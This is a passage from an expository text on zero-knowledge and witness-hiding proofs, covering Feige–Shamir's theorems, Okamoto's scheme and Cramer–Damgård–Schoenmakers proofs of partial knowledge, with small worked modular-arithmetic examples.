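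Goldreich and Krawczyk show that the difficulty applies to black-box simulators in general, which may run the verifier's program, choose its inputs and return it to earlier states, but may not examine how it works. They prove that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve any problem that has a three-message proof with negligible soundness error and a black-box simulator. The same is true for any constant number of messages if the honest verifier sends only random bits.

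For Blum's protocol, the argument uses a verifier that replies to each new set of commitments with fresh random bits, so the simulator cannot control the reply by going back and trying new commitments. Suppose the simulator produces accepting conversations after at most t calls to this verifier. If it could also do so for a false statement, a cheating prover could run it privately, pick one of the t calls at random, send that call's commitments to a real verifier, and use the real verifier's bits as the reply. With probability at least about 1/t, that call would lead to the accepting conversation and the prover would pass. This would contradict soundness, since 1/t is not negligible. The simulator therefore succeeds on true statements and almost always fails on false ones, which makes it an efficient test for whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Most complexity theorists believe that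 no such test exists.

These limits apply only to protocols with a negligible soundness error. A single round of Blum's protocol has three messages and a black-box simulator, but its soundness error is 1/2. The limits also do not rule out protocols in which the verifier has secrets. In Goldreich and Kahan's five-message proof, the verifier commits to its challenges before it sees the prover's commitments. The simulator sends commitments to dummy values, waits for the verifier to open its challenges, then rewinds the verifier and prepares commitments that fit those challenges.

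When Goldreich and Krawczyk wrote, every known zero-knowledge protocol had a black-box simulator. Other kinds of simulator now exist, and Bitansky and Shmueli's constant-round protocol uses one, so a protocol without a black-box simulator may still be zero knowledge. *From Obfuscation to the Security of Fiat-Shamir for Proofs* (Kalai, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) proves a limit that covers every kind of simulator. Under strong assumptions, no constant-round proof with negligible soundness error is zero knowledge if the honest verifier sends only random bits.

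Later work reaches similar conclusions for particular protocols from more standard assumptions. It uses the Fiat–Shamir method, which removes interaction by replacing the verifier's random bits with a hash of the statement and the prover's first message. A hash function is a fixed public rule that turns a long string into a short one. Suppose that with some hash function, no efficient prover can produce an accepting conversation for a false statement. A dishonest verifier in the interactive protocol can use the same function to choose its bits. A simulator for that verifier would produce accepting conversations for true statements but not for false ones, so it would again be an efficient test for truth. The protocol therefore cannot be zero knowledge for a problem with no such test. Dwork, Naor, Reingold and Stockmeyer observed this connection in 1999, but for a long time nobody could prove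 that suitable hash functions existed.

In this case, the verifier obtains a conversation that it could not have produced alone and that would convince anyone else who trusts the hash function, though it does not obtain a witness. WI permits this leak because the conversation looks the same whichever witness the prover used.

In *Fiat-Shamir: From Practice to Theory* (2019), Canetti and colleagues constructed suitable hash functions for some protocols. They showed that the standard protocol for square roots is not zero knowledge when repeated in parallel, under either of two assumptions. The first is that learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors, is almost as hard as possible. The second concerns encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. Peikert and Shiehian's *Noninteractive Zero Knowledge for NP from (Plain) Learning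 With Errors*, from the same year, needed only the ordinary assumption that LWE is hard.

Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum (2021), in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes*, credit these two works with settling the question for Blum's protocol too. The result applies to a natural variant in which the commitments are public-key encryptions, under a key that both parties take from a shared string. If the statement is false, anyone with the decryption key can read the sealed matrices and compute the only reply that would let the prover pass. The hash function must then make it hard to find commitments that hash to that reply.

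Holmgren and colleagues extend the result to a protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson for proving that the vertices of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The prover shuffles the colours and commits to them, the verifier names an edge, and the prover opens the colours at its two ends. If a false colouring fails on only one of 100 edges, the verifier catches it with probability 1/100, so reaching an error of 2^-40 takes about 2,760 copies of the protocol. A cheating prover can answer up to 99 of the 100 edges in each copy, so the number of dangerous replies grows exponentially with the number of copies. Holmgren and colleagues therefore hash the commitments to a short string and use an error-correcting code to expand it into a list of edges. With this code, only polynomially many short strings lead to dangerous replies, and an efficient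 algorithm can list them.

Their theorem covers every three-message protocol in which the prover commits to a string and opens the parts the verifier selects, if the prover uses their encryption-based commitments and repeats the protocol enough times. A specially designed commitment scheme might still make the parallel protocol zero knowledge. In comments on the paper, Oded Goldreich calls the original conjecture about the colouring protocol vague because it does not specify the commitment scheme. The theorem also does not cover a narrow range of repetition counts that are just large enough for negligible soundness error. Closing this gap would prove that no algorithm can find satisfying inputs for logical circuits in less than exponential time, which is a major open problem.

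### Zero knowledge under concurrent runs

Concurrent runs make simulation harder still. When a simulator returns one conversation to an earlier state, it may also undo progress in others that began in the meantime. Dwork, Naor and Sahai observed that for several known protocols, the obvious simulator can then take exponential time. Kilian and colleagues trace a series of lower bounds on the number of messages needed for concurrent zero knowledge with black-box simulators. The first ruled out four-message protocols for problems that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve, and Rosen extended the result to seven messages. Canetti, Kilian, Petrank and Rosen then showed that the number of messages must grow at least roughly in proportion to log k, where k is the security parameter and the number of simultaneous runs is at most polynomial in k.

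Kilian and colleagues construct a concurrent zero-knowledge proof for all of NP with slightly more than log² k rounds. They can use a WI proof as a component because it remains secure under any order of messages. Ananth and colleagues also use a WI proof, as the last step of their protocol against quantum verifiers. That protocol takes polynomially many rounds and is zero knowledge only up to a number of simultaneous sessions fixed in advance.

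## Witness hiding and the role of a second witness

Witness indistinguishability (WI) keeps the prover's choice of witness secret, even through many simultaneous runs. Someone who logs in by proving knowledge of a secret key is usually more concerned that the verifier might learn the key. Witness hiding (WH) addresses this concern directly. Feige and Shamir define WH separately from WI, then prove that a WI protocol is also WH when each statement has a second witness of a suitable kind.

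### Generators and invulnerability

Hiding a witness is meaningful only if the witness is hard to find in the first place (Kuykendall and Zhandry, 2020, *Towards Non-interactive Witness Hiding*). A single statement cannot be hard in this sense, because for any true statement x there is a fast program that prints a witness for x, even if nobody knows how to write that program. Finding witnesses for statements drawn at random can still be hard, because no program of reasonable size can contain witnesses for all of them.

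Feige and Shamir therefore begin with a generator G for the relation R. Given a length n, G tosses coins and outputs a pair (x, w) in R, with x of length n. For example, a generator for discrete logarithms picks a random exponent w and computes x = g^w mod p. G is invulnerable if every efficient algorithm C, given x, has only a negligible chance of outputting a witness for x. The chance is over the coin tosses of both G and C.

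C may be nonuniform, meaning it can have different built-in advice for each length n. The advice could be a table of a million solved statements, but this does not help C if the generator spreads its output over 2^500 statements. An invulnerable generator may still occasionally produce an easy statement. For example, a discrete logarithm of 0 or 1 is easy to find, but the generator almost never picks either exponent when the prime is large.

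### The definition

Let (P, V) be a proof of knowledge for R. It is witness hiding on (R, G) if there is an algorithm M, called a witness extractor, such that for every efficient nonuniform verifier V′,

Pr[V′ outputs a witness for x after a run with P] < Pr[M outputs a witness for x] + a negligible amount.

G draws x and w, and P uses w. The witness extractor M receives only x. It can run V′ and G repeatedly and read their outputs, but it must run in expected polynomial time and has no contact with P. If M is as likely as V′ to find a witness, then the proof gave V′ nothing that it could not have found without it. M differs from the knowledge extractor, which runs the prover to obtain the prover's witness.

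The left-hand side counts any witness for x, including ones the prover does not hold. A prover that always sent the alphabetically first witness would usually conceal its own, but would violate the definition if witnesses were hard to find.

When G is invulnerable, M's chance of success is negligible, and the definition reduces to the requirement that no efficient verifier outputs a witness with more than negligible probability. Haitner, Rosen and Shaltiel use this simpler form in *On the (Im)Possibility of Arthur-Merlin Witness Hiding Protocols*. They start from a distribution on which every efficient algorithm fails to find witnesses and require that every efficient verifier fail too, whatever rule determines which witness the prover gets. Their version needs no extractor, but it places no requirement on a protocol when a noticeable share of the statements is easy. Under Feige and Shamir's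 version, if 30% of the statements are easy, a verifier may find witnesses for those but for almost none of the rest.

A protocol can be witness hiding even if the prover reveals its witness on infinitely many statements, because the definition averages over the generator's output. For example, a contrived prover might behave well except on one chosen statement of each length, where it reveals its witness. An invulnerable generator almost never draws the chosen statement, since otherwise an attacker could find a witness too often by receiving one for that statement as advice. The prover can therefore be witness hiding on that generator, although it is not witness indistinguishable if the chosen statements have two witnesses.

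Averaging also restricts what the verifier may know beforehand. In WI, the auxiliary input can depend on x and may contain both witnesses. In WH, it can depend only on the length of x, because a verifier that started with a witness would have nothing left to find. *The Round Complexity of Proofs in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model* (2024) uses this kind of restriction for a verifier that can store only a limited number of qubits. Its proof runs a cheating verifier many times on the same transcript, which is possible because the verifier has no auxiliary input.

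### Partial information

Witness hiding (WH) only prevents the verifier from learning a complete witness. A protocol could reveal the first ten bits of a secret key and still be WH. The verifier could have guessed those bits with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, so revealing them raises its chance of finding the whole key by a factor of at most 1,024. If that chance was negligible before, it is still negligible.

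Feige and Shamir regard this tolerance as an advantage in some applications. A verifier in a WH protocol may obtain a transcript that no efficient simulator could have produced, and can show it to others as evidence that the conversation took place. Digital signatures need this property. If a signature were zero knowledge, anyone could forge it by running the simulator, which doesn't need the secret key. A signature can be WH, however, because it only has to prevent others from computing the key.

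### Zero knowledge implies witness hiding

Every zero-knowledge protocol is WH for every generator. The witness extractor runs the simulator for V′ on x and outputs what V′ would output on the simulated view. Checking whether this output is a witness for x is quick. If V′ found a witness noticeably more often in real runs than in simulated ones, this check would distinguish the two kinds of view, and the protocol would not be zero knowledge.

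Zero knowledge therefore implies both WI and WH. Neither of the two weaker notions implies the other.

The earlier example, in which f is a one-way permutation and the prover shows that f⁻¹(y) begins with 0 by sending f⁻¹(y), is WI but not WH. The generator picks a random string w that begins with 0 and outputs y = f(w). This generator is invulnerable, because an algorithm that found w with probability δ for these values of y would invert f on a random string with probability at least δ/2. The protocol is WI because y has only one witness. It is not WH, because the verifier receives w in every run and could almost never have found it alone.

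### Two statements in one

A protocol can be WH but not WI only if some statements have more than one witness. Feige and Shamir give a general way to construct such statements from any relation R. In the new relation, R², a statement is a pair (x₁, x₂), and a witness for the pair is a witness for x₁ or for x₂. A proof for R² shows that at least one of the two statements is true.

With the prime 11 and base 2, the discrete logarithm of 9 is 6, and that of 8 is 3. The statement (9, 8) therefore has the witnesses 6 and 3, and a prover needs only one of them. The generator for such pairs, G², runs G twice independently, discards one of the two witnesses at random, and outputs the pair of statements with the remaining witness.

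Suppose the prover first announces which of the two statements it can solve and then gives a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge for that one. The protocol is not WI, because a prover that holds 6 announces 9 and a prover that holds 3 announces 8. It is still WH on (R², G²), because the verifier learns which secret the prover has but gets no help in computing either one. The witness extractor announces one of the two statements at random and runs the zero-knowledge simulator for its proof. Since G² keeps a random witness, the announcement has the same distribution as in a real conversation, and V′ finds a witness in the simulated conversation about as often as in a real one.

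### How a cheating verifier solves the target

Feige and Shamir's Theorem 4.3 shows that if G is an invulnerable generator for R, then every witness-indistinguishable proof of knowledge for R² is witness hiding on (R², G²).

Suppose the theorem fails. Then some efficient V′ interacts with the honest prover on a random pair and, with non-negligible probability p, outputs a witness for the pair. Feige and Shamir use V′ to build an algorithm M that finds witnesses for single statements from G without interacting with a prover. M receives a target x, for which it has no witness, and proceeds as follows.

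1. M runs G to obtain a second statement x′ together with a witness w′.
2. M tosses a coin to decide whether to use the pair (x, x′) or (x′, x).
3. M runs V′ on this pair and plays the honest prover itself, using w′.
4. When V′ outputs a string, M checks whether it is a witness for x. If so, M outputs it.

V′ receives two independent statements from G and interacts with a prover that has a witness for one of them, in a random position, exactly as it would with G² and the honest prover. It therefore outputs a witness for x or x′ with probability p. M already has a witness for x′, so its success depends on how often V′ outputs one for x.

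Let a be the probability that V′ outputs a witness for x′, and let b be the probability that it outputs one for x. Then a + b is at least p. We compare a and b using a second run on the same pair, in which the prover uses w, the witness that G produced along with x. M cannot carry out this run because it does not have w, but WI still applies to the two runs, since it covers every statement and any two witnesses for it.

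Checking whether V′ has solved x is an efficient test, so WI implies that the result is almost equally likely to be positive in both runs. The two probabilities differ by at most some negligible ε. In M's own run, V′ solves x with probability b. In the imagined run, x is the statement whose witness the prover is using. Since G produced x and x′ in the same way and M ordered them by a coin toss, V′ solves x in the imagined run exactly as often as it solves x′ in M's run, which is with probability a. Thus a and b differ by at most ε, and

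b ≥ (p − ε)/2.

Suppose V′ outputs a witness in about 100 out of 1,000 runs. In about 50 of these, M gets back a witness for the statement it made up, and in the other 50 or so it gets a witness for the target. M therefore solves its target in about 5% of runs. But no efficient algorithm can succeed that often against an invulnerable generator, or with any other non-negligible probability. So V′ cannot exist, which proves the theorem.

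The coin toss in step 2 is needed because a verifier might always solve the statement on the left, which would not help M if M always put the target on the right. WI is needed because a verifier might return the same witness that the prover used. For example, if the prover simply sent its witness, V′ would succeed every time, but M would only ever get back w′. The honest prover must also be efficient, because M has to play its role.

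The argument relies on V′ responding to a pair that M has partly made up. Haitner and colleagues explain why M can rely on this, while a zero-knowledge simulator cannot. A verifier that attacks zero knowledge can be designed to respond only to one statement, so a simulator for x gains nothing by running it on others. A verifier that attacks WH has to respond to a noticeable fraction of the statements from the generator, or it could not succeed with noticeable probability.

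### Claw-free functions

For some functions, a single statement already has several suitable witnesses, so a pair of statements is unnecessary. A claw is a pair of different inputs that a function maps to the same output. A function is claw-free if no efficient algorithm can find a claw, even though many may exist, and Feige and Shamir call it proper if every output comes from at least two inputs. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a generator that picks a uniformly random input w and outputs x = f(w), where f is proper and claw-free. By this theorem, every WI proof of knowledge of an input that f maps to x is WH on this generator.

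The proof is shorter than that of Theorem 4.3 because M does not need a target. M picks a random w′, computes x′ = f(w′), and plays the prover against V′ using w′. Suppose that in 10% of runs V′ returns a preimage of x′. Since x′ has at least two preimages, M was equally likely to have picked any of them, and WI prevents V′ from learning which one M has, the returned preimage differs from w′ in at least half of those runs. M therefore finds a claw in at least about 5% of runs, which contradicts the assumption that f is claw-free.

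Squaring modulo a product of two large primes is the standard example. Modulo 15, the number 4 has the square roots 2, 7, 8 and 13. If M holds 2, getting 2 or 13 from V′ does not help M, which could have computed 13 itself as −2 modulo 15. If V′ returns 7 or 8, M can factor 15, as in the earlier example with 2 and 7. For squaring, a claw must therefore be two roots that differ by more than their sign. Because V′ cannot determine which root M holds, M can factor the modulus about half the times that V′ returns a root.

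Rosen applies the theorem to many parallel copies of the square-root protocol. Together the copies are WI, so they are WH by Theorem 4.1, even though they are not zero knowledge if learning with errors is hard. According to Feige and Shamir, the original security proof for the parallel version of an identification scheme of this kind needed detailed number-theoretic analysis, whereas the scheme's security follows as a special case of Theorem 4.1.

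No single function can be claw-free against nonuniform algorithms, because an algorithm could have a claw built in as advice. The full theorem therefore concerns a family of functions, such as squaring modulo different numbers, and Feige and Shamir omit its proof. They also note that claw-free functions are rare. Many candidate hard functions, including the discrete logarithm, do not have two inputs for each output. The pair construction still works for these functions, since it needs only a relation and an invulnerable generator.

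### When some of the statements are easy

Theorem 4.2 removes the condition that the generator be invulnerable. For any generator G, a WI proof of knowledge for R² is WH on (R², G²). This is harder to prove because the argument for Theorem 4.3 loses a factor of two. That loss does not matter in contradicting a negligible bound, but here the witness extractor must do as well as V′ up to a negligible amount.

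Suppose 30% of G's statements are easy and the rest are too hard to solve. A random pair contains at least one easy statement with probability 1 − 0.7² = 51%, so a verifier that solves 51% of pairs may have learned nothing from the prover. One run of M's procedure with this verifier solves a random target with probability 25.5%, half of 51%. If the extractor ran the procedure once for each statement in a pair, it would solve at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.745², or about 44.5%, below the required 51%.

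M can do better by trying again with a new companion statement. Let p′ be the probability that V′ solves a random pair, and let p_k be the probability that M solves a random target within k tries. Feige and Shamir's argument gives

p_(k+1) ≥ (p′ + p_k²)/2.

To see why, take two random statements, run V′ once on the pair they form, and then give each statement k more tries with companions of its own. The run on the pair solves at least one statement with probability at least p′. Both statements get solved with probability at least p_k², because the separate tries are independent. The expected number of solved statements is therefore at least p′ + p_k². By symmetry, each statement is solved within its k + 1 tries with probability at least (p′ + p_k²)/2.

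With p′ = 51%, the bound is 25.5% after one try, about 28.8% after two and about 29.6% after three. It approaches 1 − √(1 − p′), which here is 30%, the share of easy statements. The witness extractor applies this procedure to both statements in the pair and solves at least one with probability 1 − 0.7² = 51%, the same as V′.

It is still difficult to decide when M should stop, since 70% of the targets in this example will never yield a witness. The number of tries M needs depends on the share of hard statements, which is unknown to M. Estimating this share from V′'s failures can take too long, because V′ fails completely only when both statements in a pair are hard. If one statement in a million is hard, this happens about once in 10^12 random pairs.

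Feige and Shamir solve this problem with a knockout tournament among the companion statements. M runs V′ on two of them at a time, and a statement drops out when V′ finds a witness for it. The hard statements stay in and eventually meet, so complete failures occur much sooner than among random pairs. M gives up after n complete failures. It also runs an exhaustive search for a witness alongside the tournament, and together these keep its expected running time polynomial. Feige and Shamir give the proof for perfectly WI protocols and remark that the computational case requires a more careful analysis.

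### Why the witnesses must be independent

These theorems all rely on witnesses that are independent, meaning that knowing one does not help to find another. A second witness without this property gives no protection, as a padding trick shows. Let f be a one-way permutation, and let the statement be x = f(u). Define a witness for x as u followed by one extra bit, 0 or 1. Every statement then has exactly two witnesses, (u, 0) and (u, 1).

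Suppose the prover removes the extra bit and sends u. The verifier checks that f(u) = x and accepts. Its view is identical for both witnesses, so the protocol is perfectly WI. But the verifier can append a 0 or a 1 to u to obtain either witness, so the protocol is not WH. It conceals only the extra bit, which has no effect on the truth of the statement.

Kuykendall and Zhandry warn that a verifier might be able to extract some witness from a witness-indistinguishable proof even if the prover's own witness stays hidden.

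The padded function, which sends (u, b) to f(u), has two inputs for every output, as Theorem 4.1 requires, but it is not claw-free because (u, 0) and (u, 1) form a claw that anyone can write down. In the proof of the theorem, M would start with (u, 0) and half the time receive from V′ the input (u, 1), which M could already compute. The square roots 2 and 13 modulo 15 are related in the same way, since changing the sign of one gives the other, whereas finding 7 from 2 is as hard as factoring the modulus.

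The pair construction avoids the problem because G draws the two statements independently. M can produce x′ and w′ by itself, without using x, so w′ cannot help anyone find a witness for x. If it did, M could find one without running V′, and G would not be invulnerable.

Independence can be hard to establish for statements that do not come from this construction. A graph may have many Hamiltonian cycles, but someone who knows one of them might find others by changing a few edges. Feige and Shamir leave open whether simpler distributions also provide independent witnesses. For example, they ask whether WI proofs of Hamiltonicity are WH for random graphs in which each possible edge appears independently with the same probability.

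### Composing witness-hiding protocols

WH is not preserved under parallel composition, as the attack on two copies of the wrapped discrete-logarithm protocol showed. The hybrid argument for WI fails here because its attacker plays the prover in all the other runs, using witnesses from its auxiliary input. An attacker on WH cannot do this, because it would need a witness for x, which is what the protocol is meant to hide from it. Without a witness, it has no general way to supply the messages of the other runs, and the verifier may need those messages to find a witness.

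Feige and Shamir avoid this problem by establishing witness hiding only at the end. Suppose a server proves the same statement (x₁, x₂) in a thousand simultaneous runs.

1. A single run is WI, for example because it is zero knowledge.
2. By the composition theorem, the thousand runs together are WI.
3. Theorem 4.3 applies to the thousand runs as if they were one long protocol, so together they are WH.

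In the third step, M plays the prover in every run, using the witness w′ for the statement that it generated itself. If the verifier outputs a witness with probability 10% after 1,000 runs, M solves its target with probability about 5%. The probability is halved only once, regardless of the number of runs. Additional runs increase only the error from WI, which grows from ε to at most 1,000ε and remains negligible.

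This method requires two independent witnesses, so it does not apply to the wrapped discrete-logarithm protocol, whose statements have one witness each. Using that protocol on pairs would supply a second witness, but the method's first step would still fail because even a single run can reveal which witness the prover holds.

Feige and Shamir recommend thinking in terms of witness hiding when designing a cryptographic scheme and using witness indistinguishability when proving that the details are secure. Designers usually want to know that nobody can obtain the key, but proving security requires a property that is preserved under composition.

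If one-way functions exist, the method also yields, for every relation R with a generator G, a proof of knowledge for R² that is WH on (R², G²) and takes a constant number of messages. One way to build it is to translate the pair of instances into a single statement about Hamiltonian cycles and run Blum's protocol on it in parallel. The translation is unnecessary for discrete logarithms and similar problems, which have direct protocols for pairs. These protocols are perfectly WI and do not rely on unproven assumptions.

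## Protocols that build in an alternative witness

Proving knowledge of a single secret key with Blum's protocol requires committing to every entry of many large matrices. For discrete logarithms, much more efficient protocols supply the second witness directly. Other protocols add an alternative witness because a simulator needs it, although the honest prover never uses it.

Small numbers are enough to follow the arithmetic. These are the powers of 2 modulo 23:

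| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The next power, 2^11, is 1 again, so the powers form a group of order 11, and multiplying two of them means adding their exponents modulo 11. The numbers are so small that anyone can read a discrete logarithm off the table. For example, the discrete logarithm of 3 is 8.

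### Schnorr's scheme has one witness

*Proofs of Partial Knowledge and Simplified Design of Witness Hiding Protocols* (Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers, 1994) uses Schnorr's three-message protocol for proving knowledge of a discrete logarithm as its basic example. For instance, the public key could be 9 and the prover's secret 5, since 2^5 = 9 modulo 23.

1. The prover picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 4, and sends 2^4 = 16 as its commitment.
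2. The verifier sends a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The prover adds the challenge times its secret to its random number and sends the result modulo 11. Here 4 + 3 × 5 = 19, so it sends 8.

The verifier checks that 2^8 equals the commitment times 9^3. Both sides are 3.

A prover that could answer two challenges from the same commitment would have to know the secret, because anyone can compute the secret from the two answers. In the example, the answer to challenge 3 is 8, and the answer to challenge 7 would be 4 + 7 × 5 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. Dividing the difference between the answers, 8 − 6, by the difference between the challenges, 3 − 7, gives the secret, 5, modulo 11, because −4 × 5 = −20, which leaves remainder 2. Cramer and colleagues call this property special soundness. A prover that does not know the secret can therefore prepare for only one of the eleven challenges.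 In a group with 2^140 elements, one run is as convincing as 140 rounds of Blum's protocol.

Anyone can fake a conversation with an honest verifier by choosing the challenge and response first and then computing the commitment that fits. Schnorr's scheme is therefore honest-verifier zero knowledge. It is also witness indistinguishable (WI), but only trivially, because 5 is the only exponent from 0 to 10 that gives 9.

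### Okamoto's scheme has eleven

Okamoto (1992), in *Provably Secure and Practical Identification Schemes and Corresponding Signature Schemes*, changed Schnorr's scheme so that every public key has many witnesses. It uses two generators, such as 2 and 3, and the secret is a pair of exponents (s₁, s₂). The public key is 2^s₁ × 3^s₂. (Okamoto puts minus signs in front of the exponents, which makes no difference to the argument.)

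A prover with the secret (3, 4) has the public key 8 × 12 = 96, which is 4 modulo 23. The pair (2, 0) gives the same key, because 2^2 = 4. Since 3 = 2^8 modulo 23, a pair (s₁, s₂) is a witness for 4 exactly when s₁ + 8s₂ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 11. Each of the eleven values of s₂ has one matching s₁, so the witnesses are (2, 0), (5, 1), (8, 2), (0, 3), (3, 4), (6, 5), (9, 6), (1, 7), (4, 8), (7, 9) and (10, 10).

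A run with the secret (3, 4) goes like this.

1. The prover picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7, and sends 2^5 × 3^7 = 9 × 2 = 18.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 4.
3. The prover computes 5 + 4 × 3 = 17 and 7 + 4 × 4 = 23, and sends them modulo 11 as the pair (6, 1).

The verifier checks that 2^6 × 3^1 equals 18 × 4^4 modulo 23. Since 2^6 = 64 leaves remainder 18 and 4^4 = 256 leaves remainder 3, both sides reduce to 18 × 3 = 54, which leaves remainder 8.

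If the prover instead holds (2, 0) and picks 9 and 1 as its random numbers, it sends 2^9 × 3 = 6 × 3 = 18. Its answer to challenge 4 is 9 + 4 × 2 = 17 and 1 + 4 × 0 = 1, which is again (6, 1). For any of the eleven witnesses, subtracting the challenge times the witness from the response gives the one pair of random numbers with which that witness produces this transcript. Every pair of random numbers has probability 1/121, so the transcript is equally likely whichever witness the prover holds. The scheme is therefore perfectly WI, and even a verifier with unlimited time learns nothing about which witness the prover holds.

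Cramer and colleagues prove a general result for three-message protocols in which the honest verifier sends only random bits. If such a protocol is perfectly zero knowledge for the honest verifier, it is WI for every verifier, including one that computes the challenge from the commitment. The simulator has no witness, so the distributions of the commitment and of the answer to a given challenge can't depend on which witness the prover uses. A dishonest verifier can change how often each challenge comes up, but not these distributions.

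Anyone who has two different witnesses for the same key can compute the logarithm of 3 to base 2. For example, 2^3 × 3^4 = 2^2 × 3^0 gives 2 = 3^−4. Substituting 3 = 2^α gives −4α ≡ 1 (mod 11), so α = 8. In general, α is (s₁ − s₁′)/(s₂′ − s₂) modulo 11. The witnesses are therefore independent as long as nobody knows this logarithm.

Okamoto uses this to show that impersonating the prover is as hard as computing discrete logarithms. Suppose an attacker plays the verifier in many runs with the honest prover, then tries to impersonate the prover and succeeds with probability ε. Someone can use this attacker to compute the logarithm of 3 as follows.

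1. Choose a secret pair, say (3, 4), and publish the key 4.
2. Play the honest prover while the attacker asks its questions.
3. Let the attacker impersonate the prover, then rewind it and give it a different challenge after the same commitment.
4. Compute a witness from the two answers, by the same division as in Schnorr's scheme.

The attacker has seen nothing that favours (3, 4) over the other ten witnesses, so the witness in step 4 differs from (3, 4) with probability 10/11. When they differ, the two witnesses together give the logarithm. In a group of realistic size, they almost always differ.

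Step 3 needs an attacker that can answer a second challenge. Okamoto imagines a table with a row for each set of the attacker's random choices and a column for each of the 2^t challenges, and marks the entries where the attack succeeds. At least half of the marks lie in rows where the share of marks is at least ε/2. If ε exceeds 2^(1−t), every such row has at least two marks. Trying about 1/ε random entries, then about 1/ε more in the row of the first success, therefore finds two successful answers with constant probability. With t = 20, the smallest value Okamoto suggests, this works against any attacker that succeeds more often than about once in 524,288 attempts.

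The same argument fails for Schnorr's scheme, where step 4 could only return the secret chosen in step 1. To make the proof work, Okamoto's scheme adds one exponent to the key and one number to the response. The proof also assumes that the attacker does not know the logarithm of 3, but whoever set up the system might have kept it. Okamoto therefore suggests that if a central manager chooses the generators for everyone, the manager should publish evidence of having chosen them honestly.

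### Proving one of two statements

Another way to add a witness is to add a whole statement. Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, motivate the idea with a mathematician who has settled Fermat's Last Theorem, then an open problem, and wants to prove having done so without revealing whether the result is a proof or a counterexample. They consider problems where both "yes" and "no" answers have quickly checkable witnesses. The prover combines the two claims into one statement, "I have a witness for yes or a witness for no", and uses Blum's protocol to prove that it knows a witness for the combined statement.

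Cramer and colleagues did this without the graph by combining two copies of a protocol like Schnorr's and letting the prover fake one of them. Suppose the public keys are 9 and 13, and the prover knows that the logarithm of 9 is 5 but not what the logarithm of 13 is.

1. For the key 13, the prover chooses the challenge 3 and the response 4 in advance. The commitment that fits them is 2^4 divided by 13^3. This is 16 divided by 12, which is 9 modulo 23, because 12 × 9 = 108 leaves remainder 16.
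2. For the key 9, the prover picks a random number, say 6, and computes the commitment 2^6 = 18 as usual. It sends both commitments, 18 and 9.
3. The verifier sends a random total challenge, say 8.
4. The two separate challenges must add up to 8 modulo 11. The prover has already used 3 for the key 13, so the key 9 gets 5. The honest response is 6 + 5 × 5 = 31, or 9 modulo 11. The prover sends the challenges 5 and 3 with the responses 9 and 4.

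The verifier checks that 5 + 3 = 8 and that both copies are correct:

- for the key 9, 2^9 = 6, and 18 × 9^5 = 18 × 8 = 144, which is also 6
- for the key 13, 2^4 = 16, and 9 × 13^3 = 9 × 12 = 108, which is also 16

A prover that knew only the logarithm of 13, which is 7, could have produced this conversation. It would have faked the copy for the key 9 with challenge 5 and response 9, which gives the commitment 18. For the key 13, it would have picked the random number 5, sent 2^5 = 9, and answered the remaining challenge, 3, with 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, or 4 modulo 11. Each prover makes three random choices with eleven possibilities each, so given the total challenge 8, each produces this conversation with probability 1/1,331, and the proof is perfectly WI.

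A prover that knows neither logarithm can fake both copies only by fixing both challenges before it sends the commitments, so their sum matches the verifier's total with probability 1/11. A prover that can answer two different totals from the same commitments must change at least one of the separate challenges, and special soundness then gives the logarithm of that key. For example, if the total were 2, the challenge for the key 9 would be 10 and the response would be 6 + 10 × 5 = 56, or 1 modulo 11. Combining these with the earlier challenge 5 and response 9 gives the logarithm (9 − 1)/(5 − 10) = 5 modulo 11.

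If a generator draws the two keys independently, this proof is witness hiding (WH) by the theorem about independent witnesses. Nobody had shown this property for Schnorr's scheme itself when Cramer and colleagues wrote. The proof takes about as much work as running Schnorr's scheme twice. The method needs no commitments based on unproven assumptions, and its two parts can come from different protocols. For example, a prover can show that it knows either a discrete logarithm or a root modulo a composite number, as in the RSA cryptosystem, without revealing which.

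### Proving k of n statements

Cramer and colleagues extend the method to a prover that knows k of n secrets by treating the separate challenges as shares of the total. In a secret sharing scheme, a dealer splits a secret into shares so that large enough groups of people can recover it and smaller groups learn nothing about it. Shamir's scheme does this with a polynomial whose value at 0 is the secret and whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the shares.

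In a proof that the prover knows k out of n keys, the challenges must lie on a polynomial of degree at most n − k whose value at 0 is the verifier's total challenge. The prover fakes the n − k copies it cannot answer, which fixes their challenges. These n − k challenges and the total determine the polynomial, which the prover then evaluates to get the challenges for the k keys it knows.

In a proof of knowledge of two secrets out of three, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the prover fakes the third copy with challenge 2 and the verifier's total is 8. The line through 8 at position 0 and 2 at position 3 has the values 6 and 4 at positions 1 and 2, which are the challenges for the first two copies. A prover with only one secret would have to fake two copies, and their challenges would determine the line, and therefore the total, before the verifier sent it.

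If a prover can answer two different totals, the corresponding polynomials differ at 0, so they agree at no more than n − k positions. They therefore differ at k or more positions, each of which reveals a secret, and this makes the protocol sound.

The choice of sharing scheme affects how much computation the protocol needs. In a later version of the paper, Cramer, Schoenmakers and Damgård (1995) count about 2n(n − k) multiplications to compute the challenges with Shamir's scheme and about 2nk with a matrix-based scheme. For one secret out of 100, Shamir's scheme needs about 19,800 multiplications and the matrix scheme about 200. They recommend the matrix scheme when k is at most half of n.

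The method also works for other rules about which sets of secrets are enough, provided that adding a secret to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The guarantee depends on the rule. Suppose a company requires the director's key and either of two deputies' keys. Cramer and colleagues show that a verifier cannot compute a sufficient set, but their theorem does not rule out its learning the director's key, which is in every such set. When no secret is indispensable, as in any k-of-n proof with k below n, the verifier cannot compute even one secret. The argument is the same as for pairs of statements, except that the target is hidden among n − 1 other keys, so the chance of success falls by a factor of at most about n instead of two.

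### Ring signatures

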